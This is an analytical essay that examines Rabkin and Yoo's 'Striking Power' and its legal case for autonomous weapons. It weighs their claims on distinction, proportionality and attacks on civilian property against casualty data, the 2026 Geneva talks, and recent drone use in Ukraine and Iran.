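# John Yoo's case in "Striking Power" for the legality of robotic and autonomous weapons

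## The book, the laws of war and the two claims it makes

*Striking Power* (2017), by the American law professors Jeremy Rabkin and John Yoo, is about how robots, cyber weapons and space weapons change war, and how the law should change in response. Rabkin and Yoo argue that armed robots, including those that choose their own targets, can fight within the law and may shed less blood than soldiers. They also argue that the law has grown too strict, and that states with precise weapons should be free to strike some things it now protects.

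Yoo teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and Rabkin at George Mason University's law school, according to their author note in The Federalist. Yoo is better known, mostly for his work in the Justice Department after the attacks of September 11, 2001. There he wrote memos arguing that waterboarding and other harsh interrogation methods might be legal, which were later nicknamed the "torture memos". KQED's *UC Law Professor John Yoo on Changing the Rules of War* (2017), a radio interview about the book, also covered the memos, though they have no bearing on whether a robot can tell a soldier from a civilian.

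The preface starts from a political problem in 2017. President Trump wanted a more forceful foreign policy but was wary of risking American lives and spending money on it. Rabkin and Yoo think technology can solve this by making force cheaper and more precise, which would let the United States act against terrorists, nuclear proliferation and mass atrocities without sending large armies. Much of this force would be used to coerce an enemy's leaders into a settlement, not only to destroy their army. The first two chapters cover the history of war and weapons. Chapters 3 and 4 cover the history of the law, which Rabkin and Yoo think went wrong in the 1970s (chapter 4 is titled "How the Law of War Was Hijacked"). Chapter 5 covers robots, and chapters 6 and 7 cover cyber and space weapons.

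Yoo also wrote an article on his own, *Embracing the Machines: Rationalist War and New Weapons Technologies*, which the California Law Review published in 2017. "Rationalist" refers to a school of political science that treats war as a failed bargain. Fighting harms both sides, so two states that knew each other's strength and resolve would usually do better to settle. Rabkin and Yoo use the same reasoning throughout the book's first chapter. They suggest that Saddam Hussein seized Kuwait because he expected no serious opposition, and that robotic and cyber strikes give states a way to signal resolve before a dispute reaches that point. However, a strike that risks no lives on the attacking side is weak evidence of resolve, because the attacker risks little by launching it.

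### The legal terms

International law on war has two parts. *Jus ad bellum* is the law on when a state may use force at all. Under the United Nations Charter that means, roughly, in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. *Jus in bello*, or the laws of war, governs how force may be used once fighting has begun, regardless of who was right to start it. A robot could therefore keep every rule of *jus in bello* while fighting in a war that nobody had any right to start. Rabkin and Yoo quote one of the most common complaints about drones from Philip Alston, then a UN human rights expert: "they make it easier to kill without risk to a State's forces." This complaint mostly concerns the decision to fight. Rabkin and Yoo do not really deny the effect, and they say openly that they want states to use force more often.

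Within the laws of war, three ideas carry most of the argument about robots.

- **Distinction** is the rule that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian property.
- A **military objective** is an object that contributes to military action and whose destruction brings a definite military advantage. It has to pass both halves of that test.
- **Proportionality** is the rule against attacks whose expected incidental harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

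Suppose an army moves ammunition over a bridge. The bridge helps the army fight, and losing it would slow the army down, so it is a military objective. If commuters are also on the bridge, the attacker has to weigh their expected deaths against the advantage of cutting the road. Whether the attack is lawful depends on what the attacker could foresee, not on how many people actually die. Destroying a department store that belongs to the president's brother might hurt the regime more than destroying the bridge. But the store contributes nothing to the fighting, so the attacker may not target it, even if no civilians would die.

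Those definitions come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that codified distinction and proportionality. More than 170 states have joined it, but the United States has not. In 1987 President Reagan told the Senate that the Protocol was "fundamentally and irreconcilably flawed" and that he would not submit it in any form. Rabkin and Yoo rely on this refusal. By their own account, Reagan's chief complaint was that the treaty gave the status of lawful combatants to guerrillas who do not distinguish themselves from civilians. His message gives much weaker support to Rabkin and Yoo's second complaint, that the Protocol widened the class of protected civilian targets.

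### Drones and autonomous weapons

The book uses "robot" for two kinds of weapon, as a review in Lawfare points out. A remotely piloted drone is an unmanned aircraft whose human operator decides when to fire. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The second definition follows the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons. It covers weapons that a person supervises and can stop from attacking, because it depends on what the machine can do unaided. The Pentagon's 2023 update of the directive kept this test in almost the same words. But Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, called for an update and complained that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapon" means.

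Rabkin and Yoo do defend the two separately. In *Killer Robots Will Save Human Lives* (2017), an essay adapted from the book, they compare drones to long-range artillery and ballistic missiles, which also do damage from a distance. They argue that distance alone breaks no law, which seems right. For autonomous weapons they offer different precedents: land mines, which explode without any human identifying the victim, and cruise missiles, which follow a programmed path. The mine is an awkward choice. The Pentagon's directive leaves mines out of its scope, while Al Qubaisi (2025), in *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI*, counts them as autonomous. Even if they do count, some 160 states have banned the anti-personnel kind, largely because it explodes regardless of who steps on it.

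The separation also matters for evidence. The strike record that Rabkin and Yoo cite for the precision of robots comes from piloted drones, so it shows what good cameras and guided missiles can do when a person chooses each target.

### Custom, standards and early bans

Rabkin and Yoo object to how the Protocol was made as well as to what it says. Customary law arises from what states consistently do and accept as binding, not from a treaty text. Rabkin and Yoo say the laws of war grew this way for centuries, as armies met new weapons, learned what they did, and formed habits that became law. In 1977 diplomats tried to settle the rules in advance, before cruise missiles, satellite positioning or the internet. Lawyers and judges then began treating the treaty as custom, so that it could bind even states that had rejected it. Rabkin and Yoo's main example is a 1996 opinion of the International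 Court of Justice, which described the humanitarian treaties as showing the "normal conduct and behaviour expected of States". They think this is backwards, because custom depends on what states do rather than what they promise, and much of the fighting since 1977 has not followed the Protocol.

They have a point about method, but it supports less than they suggest. They concede that armies distinguished between combatants and civilians long before any treaty required it, and that the United States accepted much of the Protocol as a restatement of existing practice. The rule of distinction therefore holds even under their own theory of law. Their argument from violations also has a standard reply. In 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the same court held that a state confirms a rule when it breaks it and then defends itself by pleading an exception. A government that bombs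 a market and insists it was an arms depot therefore confirms the rule against bombing markets.

Rabkin and Yoo also prefer standards to rules. A rule fixes the answer in advance, and their example is contributory negligence, under which an injured person who was at all careless recovers nothing. A standard such as "reasonableness" lets a judge look at all the circumstances afterwards. Rules are easy to apply and their results are easy to predict, but they give bad answers in cases their drafters never imagined. Standards take more time and information to apply but more often produce the right result. Nobody knows enough about a new weapon to draft good rules for it, so Rabkin and Yoo would leave the question to later commanders and judges.

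This argument is sensible for most weapons but strange for autonomous ones. A standard works because someone on the spot applies it. An autonomous weapon removes that person from the decision to fire, so the people who build and test its software have to settle much of what "reasonable" will mean before the battle starts. This is uncomfortably close to the advance drafting that Rabkin and Yoo distrust in diplomats. A commander still decides whether to activate the weapon, and perhaps the standard can apply to that decision, but it is a much coarser decision than whether to fire at a particular target.

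Finally, "Striking Power" argues that early bans fail. The Second Lateran Council urged a ban on the crossbow in 1139, and the Holy Roman Emperor Conrad III made its use a capital crime. Neither worked, because a peasant with a crossbow could kill an armoured knight and no commander wanted to give that up. The Washington naval conference of 1922 limited battleships, but Japan evaded the limits and sea power moved to aircraft carriers instead. Rabkin and Yoo accept that limits sometimes hold. Armies spare prisoners because they want their own men spared, and states will drop a weapon that leaves neither side better off. Rabkin and Yoo say robots are different because robots promise a real advantage, some states will gain far more than others, and nobody yet knows which states those will be.

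The history is more mixed than this. The chapter first presents the ban on chemical weapons as a failure, because some states have used gas despite the 1925 treaty, and a few pages later as a success. Both descriptions are partly true, which suggests that bans can't simply be sorted into those that work and those that don't. *Striking Power* also mentions blinding lasers as a weapon whose suffering outweighs its use. States banned them in 1995, before any army had fielded them in war, so a ban doesn't require battlefield experience. Bans seem to depend on whether strong states think they are giving up anything valuable, and the book's cost-benefit reasoning explains this better than its claim that war comes first and law follows.

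### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Rabkin and Yoo used that reasoning in 2017 to predict that states would be unlikely to accept treaty limits on these weapons until they knew how the weapons would affect the balance of power, and that attempts to require human control of robots would fail. Nine years later, there is some evidence to test these predictions against.

The forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. They set up an expert group on autonomous weapons in 2016. The Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* recounts that the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles in 2019, including that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons. The group then had until 2026 to agree on a draft for a possible new instrument. At the review conference that November, seven states (Austria,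 Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed opening treaty negotiations. The parties instead agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explains that the resulting rules could be binding or optional.

Most states wanted more than this. More than 100 pushed for a new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. Russia did most of the blocking. The fullest account is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* by Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty but gives specific details. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. Russia and the United States then both weakened the text, and the majority made repeated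 concessions to win their support. At about two o'clock on the last night, the draft still referred to negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and both were gone by half past three. The United States had also been open about its reluctance. In the 2025 National Security Strategy, it vows to dominate autonomous weapons, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

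The prediction came true, but this is weak evidence for the book's reasoning, because a forum in which any one of 128 states can block agreement will produce few treaties on any weapon. By the Guardian's count, this one has produced no new weapons law in 30 years. The result also doesn't show that states in general prefer to wait for experience, since a large majority was ready to negotiate. It fits the book's narrower claim that the states which expect to gain most from a weapon will refuse limits on it.

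The majority could still write a treaty elsewhere without the holdouts, as Løvold urges. States did that with anti-personnel mines in 1997. Russia, China and the United States never joined, and in 2025 five members that border Russia gave notice that they were leaving. Rabkin and Yoo would presumably say this supports their argument. A treaty on autonomous weapons that at least one leading military power joined and complied with would count against it, but so far there is none.

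### Two claims

It helps to pull apart two things that Rabkin and Yoo tend to argue together.

**Claim A** is that robots, including autonomous ones, can obey the existing laws of war. This depends on how well the machines perform and on what the law requires of the people who use them. Some critics think the law already rules it out. Tech Policy Press' *Defining Moral Reasoning as Supply Chain Risk Threatens America's AI Advantage* argues that Articles 48, 51 and 57 of the Protocol require human judgment in targeting, which would make fully autonomous weapons unlawful however accurate they were. The text allows that reading but does not require it. The articles do not mention machines, and Article 57 places its duties on those who "plan or decide upon an attack", which fairly well describes a commander who launches an autonomous weapon.

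**Claim B** is that states should loosen the law to make use of the new precision. In the book's preface, Rabkin and Yoo write that the law "need not fuss over the line" between military targets and protected civilian property, now that a drone can hit a single target. On this view, the department store might become a lawful target if wrecking it would push the president towards a settlement without killing anyone.

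The two claims are independent. Someone can believe that a machine will respect the legal distinction between the bridge and the store better than a frightened young soldier, and conclude that the distinction should stay because it is now easier to respect. It is also possible to distrust autonomous weapons entirely and still think that a human pilot with a guided missile should be allowed to hit the empty store at night. Better sensors and software could strengthen the case for A, but they would help B much less, because B depends on whether hurting an enemy's economy makes its leaders give in, and on what happens when the enemy claims the same right.

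## Distinction: whether machines choose targets better than soldiers

Whether robots can satisfy the rule of distinction depends mostly on how often they hit the wrong people. Rabkin and Yoo expect them to do this less often than soldiers, because machines don't get tired, panic or fear for their lives. Drones can also watch a target for much longer than a pilot in a cockpit can. In one of the book's examples, a Reaper drone follows a man in Iraq for weeks while analysts work out whether he is an Islamic State commander or an innocent. The crew can then wait until he is away from civilians, and can hold fire if someone walks into view. Because the laws of war exist to reduce suffering, Rabkin and Yoo think the law should favour the weapon that makes fewer mistakes, and they write that robots "may even be morally required".

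That line closes their passage on piloted drones. On autonomous weapons, they conclude that if programmers can build a robot that makes fewer errors and does less collateral damage than a human fighter, armies should choose the robot. It is hard to reject this without holding that a person must make every decision to kill, whatever the results. But the conclusion depends on whether anyone can build such a robot, and the book offers little evidence on that.

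The law does not require a robot to choose targets better than a soldier does. Under Additional Protocol I, an attacker must do everything feasible to verify a target and, in case of doubt, treat a person as a civilian. A soldier who makes an honest and reasonable mistake has not broken the rule. So an army could lawfully use a robot that sometimes kills civilians by mistake, and perhaps even one that is slightly worse at choosing targets than a good soldier. To show that robots are morally required, Rabkin and Yoo need the stronger claim that robots are better than soldiers at it.

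### Two casualty counts

Rabkin and Yoo's main figure is for Pakistan, where they say American drone strikes killed 158 civilians and 2,789 fighters from the Taliban, al-Qaeda and allied groups from 2006 to 2015. By this count, which comes from the Long War Journal, civilians were about 5% of the dead. The journal belongs to a Washington think tank, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. Later in the same chapter, they cite a count from "outside groups" of over 3,000 suspected militants and over 1,000 civilians killed in the Middle East and East Africa, which puts the civilian share at about 25%. This second count draws on the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Rabkin and Yoo do not comment on the difference.

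The two counts cover different places, so both could be right. But any such count depends on how someone decided who was a militant. If a strike kills a farmer whom analysts mistook for a fighter, he may be recorded as a fighter. The mistakes that matter most for distinction can therefore make the civilian share look lower than it is. The endnote for the second count cites a 2015 New York Times article whose headline says the United States "Is Often Unsure About Who Will Die".

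Neither count has a comparison group. Rabkin and Yoo compare the strikes with the Second World War and Vietnam, where air forces would have dropped thousands of bombs to destroy what a few drones can destroy now. By 2010, though, the realistic alternative was a crewed aircraft carrying the same missiles, and they accept that drones should be about as accurate as those aircraft. Drones do have the advantage of giving crews more time to look, but this comes from long endurance and a rested crew on the ground, not from software.

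### Half a million miles

For machines that act without a crew, *Striking Power* cites Google's self-driving cars, which had gone more than half a million miles without an accident, and compares them with American drivers, who travel about 3 trillion miles a year with 32,000 deaths. Half a million miles is too short a distance to compare death rates. Human driving causes about one death per 94 million miles, so average drivers would be expected to cause about 0.005 deaths over half a million miles and would have a 99.5% chance of causing none. A self-driving car would have to go about 280 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than a human driver. The accident-free claim was also out of date by 2017, because a Google car had hit a bus in California in February 2016.

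The evidence on cars is much better now. Google's project became Waymo, whose driverless cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, according to the company's own safety analyses. So Rabkin and Yoo were right about the cars, though the numbers they used didn't support their conclusion. The cars still make odd mistakes. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after some of them drove past stopped school buses.

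That kind of confusion is rare and usually accidental on a road, but in war the enemy works to cause it. Most people near a car want it to detect them and recognise what they are. Soldiers hide, build decoys and sometimes dress as civilians, and they change how they look once they learn which features a machine uses to identify targets. Armies also get worse feedback. Waymo soon finds out when one of its cars hits someone, and its engineers can correct the fault, but an army that kills the wrong person from the air may never find out, so it has much less to learn from.

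### From piloted drones to autonomous weapons

Autonomous drones would share some of the advantages that Rabkin and Yoo claim for piloted ones, since software doesn't panic or seek revenge. But calling off a strike requires a radio link, and so does drawing on the judgment of analysts who have watched a man for weeks. "Striking Power" notes that states will most want autonomy where an enemy can cut that link. The best evidence for restraint in drone strikes therefore comes from operations with a working link, where an army least needs autonomy.

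Rabkin and Yoo also point to weapons that already fire without a human decision. They call land mines "primitive versions of robotic warfare" and expect newer ones, with limited lifespans and remote monitoring, to spare more civilians. These features would help with mines left behind after a war. But a mine that switches itself off after a month still can't tell a soldier from a child during that month, and most states have banned anti-personnel mines for roughly this reason. Cruise missiles are also a weak precedent, because they usually fly to a target that a person has already picked.

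The Navy's Phalanx gun is a better example. It uses radar and a computer to shoot down missiles that come in too fast for a crew to handle, and it meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. However, an object diving at a warship at several hundred miles an hour is almost never civilian. Phalanx shows that an autonomous weapon can comply with distinction when the target is easy to recognise, but it is little evidence that one could do so in a village, where fighters are harder to tell from civilians.

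Recognition can fail even in the air. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the Iraqi air force was barely flying, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. According to the British inquiry into the Tornado's loss, the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile, and the battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired. The Tornado case is a warning about human supervision as well as autonomy, because the crew believed the system. A person who has a minute to check a computer's answer and no independent information may add very little.

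### The case for a ban

*Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and a clinic at Harvard Law School, called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, arguing that they appeared "incapable of abiding by key principles" of the laws of war. In one of its examples, a mother runs towards her children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A person would recognize a frightened parent and a game, but a machine might classify them as two armed people and a third one charging. Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor at Notre Dame, similarly argues that conscience, common sense and intuition seem impossible to program.

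Rabkin and Yoo answer that O'Connell assumes human decisions are special without asking what moral values are at stake. This answer is too quick, because common sense gets the classification right in the toy-gun case and so affects the error rate that Rabkin and Yoo care about. The critics' argument has a weakness too, because "incapable" was a prediction about technology. Good AI models can now describe a scene like this from a photograph, which no software could do reliably in 2012. It is still unclear whether a cheap chip on a small drone can do it through smoke, from a bad angle and against people trying to fool it.

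Kevin Jon Heller argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and acts on that reasoning, when decades of psychology show that real people under stress do none of these things reliably. This seems right, and it refutes arguments that simply list human virtues, but it doesn't show that machines are better. Both Heller's argument and the sentence about choosing the robot also leave out a third option, which is a person using the same sensors and recognition software, with the power to refuse. If the robot is more accurate than a frightened infantryman but less accurate than a rested operator with software to help, the humane choice is the operator wherever the communications link works and there is time to think.

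In a reply to Human Rights Watch, Michael Schmitt (2013), a scholar of the laws of war, distinguished weapons that are unlawful in themselves from unlawful uses of lawful weapons. A weapon is indiscriminate in itself only if nobody can aim it at a specific military objective in any setting. An autonomous weapon that recognises tanks but can't tell fighters from civilians could be lawful against a tank column in empty desert or warships far from shipping lanes, although using it in a town could be a crime.

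The share of civilians among a weapon's targets depends on where it is used as well as how accurately it classifies people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software correctly classifies 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians. In a trench where 99 people in 100 are fighters, almost everyone it marks as a target will be a fighter. In a town of 1,000 people where 50 are fighters, the same software will correctly mark about 48 fighters and wrongly mark about 48 civilians, so half of its targets will be civilians. A single accuracy figure therefore can't establish whether a weapon complies with the principle of distinction. The same problem applies to any classifier, and to soldiers.

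In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2025) extends this reply, arguing that critics misunderstand the principle, define autonomous weapons too broadly, and ignore how armies develop and deploy them. The point about definitions is fair, because if the definition includes Phalanx, it is false that autonomous weapons in general cannot meet the requirement of distinction. But how armies deploy these weapons is a question of fact, and their practice can change during a war.

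Schmitt's point defeats the argument that the rule of distinction alone makes every autonomous weapon illegal, but it does not defeat the case for a treaty. States can ban a weapon that has some lawful uses if they expect armies to use it unlawfully as well. Many states have banned anti-personnel mines by treaty, even though mines can be used lawfully in a fenced and marked border strip.

### Ukraine and Iran

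One manufacturer is the only source for what might be the first killings by fully autonomous drones. In June 2026 the head of Aero Center, a Ukrainian drone company, described a one-off test in which quadcopters flew to the front line and switched on "Terminator", an AI mode meant to find and attack any target in a set area. Piloted drones sent afterwards found a couple of dead Russian soldiers, and the company inferred that the autonomous drones had killed them. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) relays this account from Ars Technica and New Scientist. Toggweiler's *Ukraine* dates the test to two years earlier and adds that the drones destroyed a lorry.

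Nobody has said how these drones compared with human pilots. As described, the test also didn't require the software to tell soldiers from civilians. An order to attack any target in an area complies with the law only if the people who set the area's boundaries know there are no civilians inside. The law also protects soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, and such an order makes little allowance for them.

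On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men in their forties. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) relays a New York Times account from Ukrainian officers and from specialists who examined the wreckage. By their account, operators sent the drone to that particular station, but the software chose the target itself on the last stretch. Its makers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building and blew up short of the tanks. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

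Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts think these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. The drone made its final approach without human control, but people chose the petrol station and decided that propane tanks were worth hitting. Better target recognition would not have saved anyone, because a drone that worked perfectly would have hit the tanks, possibly with a worse result. Rabkin and Yoo mostly treat unlawful killing as a result of error, which precision reduces. But precision also helps an army that aims at civilian places on purpose or doesn't much care whether it hits them.

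The hardware also differs greatly from the Reaper in the book. Ukrainian investigators took the lack of remote-control antennas on other Russian drones as one sign that they flew autonomously. The computer inside was an Nvidia module that costs a few hundred dollars. A drone like this doesn't watch anyone for weeks, and without a link no operator can call off its attack. Armies may build better ones, but Russia, under pressure, has sent the cheap version into a city.

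Ukraine has been more cautious, although few countries have a stronger reason to use whatever works. A researcher quoted in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* had heard "we don't trust technology yet" from every branch of the Ukrainian military. Engineers can combine a chip that recognises targets with one that flies the drone, so that the drone could find and strike a target alone, but commanders did not allow it. A Ukrainian commander also said in the coverage of the "Terminator" test that his pilots use only semi-autonomous drones. Such statements deserve some discount because they are good publicity, but they still count as evidence because keeping people in the loop makes it harder for an army short of soldiers to fight.

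None of these accounts includes an error rate. The figures armies advertise tend to measure speed. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* reports Ukraine's claim that its Avengers platform identifies targets in 2.2 seconds, but not how often it identifies them correctly. Ukraine's top defence AI official expects many more autonomous interceptors and ground robots, according to Euromaidan Press' *AI makes it possible to automate parts of kill chain* (2026). The interceptors should pose the fewest problems for distinction, since they target other drones.

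In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, American commanders used AI tools to sort intelligence and said that people made the final decisions about targets. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 100 people, most of them children. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary American inquiry had traced the strike to outdated intelligence about the site, which had once been part of the naval base next door. The report did not establish that AI had picked the school. But the weapon seems to have gone where its users sent it, and a robot given the same coordinates would have done no better. Fatigue and panic, the human failings that the book dwells on, don't explain a mistake like this one.

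### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the same month, Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that current frontier AI was not reliable enough for such weapons and would put American soldiers and civilians at risk. If he was right, the condition in Rabkin and Yoo's argument had not been met. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

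Amodei did not object to autonomous weapons in principle, and wrote that they might one day be critical to national defence. He and Rabkin and Yoo could agree on the conditional and differ only on the facts. His view deserves weight because he knows the models well and the refusal put a large customer at risk. But he was writing about large general-purpose models, which are quite unlike the radar software in Phalanx or a small program that looks for propane tanks, and those models have improved a great deal since February.

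A better test would give the same footage, including decoys and fighters in civilian clothes, to soldiers working alone, software working alone, and soldiers using the software. The testers would publish how often each group chose to fire on a civilian and how often it let a real fighter go. They would have to repeat the test as the enemy adapted. Until armies publish results like these, the claim behind "choose the robot", that the robot picks targets better than soldiers do, remains unproven, at least where civilians and fighters are mixed together.

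## Proportionality and attacks on civilian property

Even a robot that identified every object correctly would need rules about what it may attack and how much harm to bystanders is acceptable. Rabkin and Yoo want to change both rules. They object that proportionality requires a commander to weigh civilian harm against "concrete and direct" military advantage, although the two have no common measure. The commander would have to assign a value to an enemy civilian's life and balance it against, for example, the capture of a hill.

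"Striking Power" cites several authorities to show that the proportionality rule is imprecise. W. Hays Parks argued that the rule has almost no content beyond stopping commanders from targeting civilians for no military benefit. William Boothby expects reasonable commanders to agree about most cases but admits that there is no formula. The Pentagon concedes in its 2015 law of war manual that the answer in a given case "may be subjective and imprecise".

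This complaint is odd because proportionality is a flexible standard, and Rabkin and Yoo elsewhere prefer flexible standards to fixed rules. Even a vague test can settle particular cases. In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that an American missile strike on a sports complex in the Iranian town of Lamerd was disproportionate, because the attackers had chosen a weapon that scatters fragments over a wide area. The mission didn't need to set a value on a human life to reach that conclusion, though Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks it should have done more to make its case.

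Rabkin and Yoo's more important complaint is that the proportionality rule counts only military advantage. It does not count the benefit of pressing the enemy's leaders to settle, even if an attack for that purpose would kill fewer people than a battle. Commanders who want to apply such pressure have to find a military excuse, such as calling a road a supply route or a telephone exchange part of a command network. Rabkin and Yoo would rather states admitted that they were attacking to force a settlement.

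### What the new test would change

*Striking Power* would instead ask "whether the costs of an attack significantly outweigh its benefits" in bringing the war to a quicker and less destructive end. The costs include all military and civilian losses. The benefits include territory and lives saved, as well as success in pressing the enemy's leaders to concede.

Weighing enemy soldiers' deaths against an attack's benefits would change the law considerably. The law now lets an army kill any number of enemy soldiers who are still able to fight and haven't surrendered. Under the new test, bombing a barracks full of conscripts could be unlawful if it did little to end the war. In this respect, the proposal is stricter than existing law and arguably more humane. Rabkin and Yoo don't dwell on this restriction, and the Pentagon seems very unlikely to accept it.

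Rabkin and Yoo keep the ban on aiming at civilians but propose much looser rules for property, finding the duty "less compelling regarding civilian infrastructure or property". This would change distinction as well as proportionality. Under current law, an attacker may not aim at an object that isn't a military objective, however large the benefit. If pressure on leaders counts as a benefit, almost anything a country would miss could become a target, protected only by the proportionality test. Vitkowsky (2017), in *Will Emerging Weapons Change the Law of War?*, calls this probably the book's most radical legal claim and credits Rabkin and Yoo with not disguising it as a reading of the existing rules.

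One advantage of the new test is that it weighs the lives an attack would take against the lives an earlier peace would save. This partly answers the complaint that there is no common measure, but the attacker now has to predict how the war will end.

### A barracks and a power station

Suppose a war is killing 50 people a day, counting both sides. An air force could bomb a barracks, killing 200 soldiers and five civilians who live next door. It expects this to end the war five days sooner, which would save 250 lives. Or it could disable a power station that supplies only civilians. The strike itself would kill nobody, and the air force estimates a 20% chance that the blackout would make the enemy's leaders settle 20 days sooner. On average, that would shorten the war by four days and save 200 lives.

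Existing law would almost certainly allow the attack on the barracks, because the soldiers are lawful targets and five civilian deaths are unlikely to be excessive for the loss of 200 troops. But it forbids the attack on the power station, however many lives that attack might save. The new test allows both attacks and favours the one on the power station, which would kill no one.

Suppose the blackout also stops water pumps and hospital equipment, and 500 civilians die over the following months. The strike causes 500 deaths to save 200 lives, so it fails the new test too.

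| | Barracks | Power station, no later deaths | Power station, 500 later deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives lost | 205 | 0 | 500 |
| Expected lives saved | 250 | 200 | 200 |
| Existing law | Lawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| New test | Lawful | Lawful | Unlawful |

If the air force instead put the chance of a settlement at 50%, it would expect the strike to save 500 lives, and the strike would be lawful again, even though only the attacker's opinion of the enemy's leaders had changed.

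Lawyers also disagree about which later deaths an attacker has to count. Rabkin and Yoo count "all military and civilian losses", which should include the 500. The Pentagon counts fewer. Lawfire's *Two distinct reasons striking Iran's power plants is lawful* (2026), by the retired Air Force lawyer Charles Dunlap, quotes the Pentagon's manual. Under the manual, commanders should consider patients who would die very soon after a strike because their hospital loses power, but they may ignore "remote harms". The Pentagon reasons that such harms are hard to predict and that the government in control of the population is mainly responsible for protecting it. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks attackers must count these "reverberating effects". If American commanders applied the new test but still counted deaths as the manual does, they could leave out most of the 500, and the strike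 would pass.

### Iraq, Serbia and the Cold War

Rabkin and Yoo argue that states already attack civilian property in war. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition destroyed almost all of Iraq's electric grid. But the coalition justified the strikes on the grounds that Iraq could reroute power from civilian plants to its armed forces. That reasoning fits the existing definition of a military objective, so the strikes don't establish a right to attack civilian property.

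Whether the strikes were proportionate is still disputed. A study in the New England Journal of Medicine estimated that there were more than 46,900 excess deaths among children under five in Iraq after the war began. *What will happen if Trump attacks Iran's electricity grid?* links these deaths to the destruction of the grid. The study can't show how many of them the blackout caused, because sanctions and the uprisings after the war also killed children. Still, cities without power can't pump or clean their water, and even a small fraction of these deaths would outnumber the few at the power stations.

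In the 1999 Kosovo war, NATO hit Serbian power stations, bridges and a tractor factory. If American officials were right that the factory also made tank parts, it was a military objective under existing law. The power stations are a harder case. Michael Short, the American general who ran the air campaign, said that on the first night "the power should have gone off", so that leading citizens of Belgrade would ask President Milosevic why they were suffering. This is the book's best evidence that a commander wanted to coerce civilians. But according to an endnote, Short insisted two years later that each strike had aimed at a valid military target and that any effect on morale was "a peripheral result". A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal recommended against an investigation, but it doubted that demoralising the population could count as a military advantage.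 The Kosovo strikes are therefore disputed practice, and they do little to create new customary law because NATO never claimed a right to attack purely civilian property.

Rabkin and Yoo have better legal support in a 2005 ruling of the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which the book also cites. Ethiopia had bombed a nearly finished Eritrean power station. A majority of the commission held that the station was a military objective, partly because its loss would put "effective pressure" on Eritrea to end the war. This comes close to counting coercion as a benefit. But the station was also meant to supply power to a port that had a naval base, and the commission spoke of economic losses from attacks on military objectives, so the ruling doesn't cover attacks on a power station that serves only civilians.

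Nuclear deterrence is the oddest precedent Rabkin and Yoo cite. The superpowers aimed thousands of missiles at each other's cities, and Rabkin and Yoo say that keeping the peace justified this. But if those threats worked, they worked because nobody carried them out. Firing the missiles would have plainly breached the ban on attacking civilians, which Rabkin and Yoo want to keep. A policy of actually destroying power stations therefore needs a different defence.

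### Whether pressure works

The new test depends on the forecast that hurting an economy will make leaders give in, and such attacks have a poor record of doing so. Another of the book's endnotes cites Robert Pape's *Bombing to Win* (1996), which found that air attacks on economic and political targets had not coerced governments, although attacks on armies could. Thomas Griffith, then a US Air Force major, studied attacks on national power systems and concluded that the only sound reason for them was to slow arms production in a long war. In 1991, Iraq lost most of its electricity within days, but Saddam Hussein kept his army in Kuwait until the coalition's ground offensive more than a month later. Kosovo is the best case for coercion, because Milosevic gave in after 78 days without a ground invasion, but he had also lost Russia's support, and NATO was openly discussing an invasion.

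Perez (2019), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bots*, accuses Rabkin and Yoo of treating possibilities as near certainties. He also compares their reasoning with that of German lawyers in the First World War, who defended submarine attacks on merchant ships partly by arguing that a quick war is the most humane. The comparison is a little unfair, because those attacks killed civilian crews, which Rabkin and Yoo would not allow. But the German case is a good warning about forecasts. In December 1916, the head of the German naval staff predicted that unrestricted submarine warfare would make Britain seek peace within five months. The campaign instead helped bring the United States into the war.

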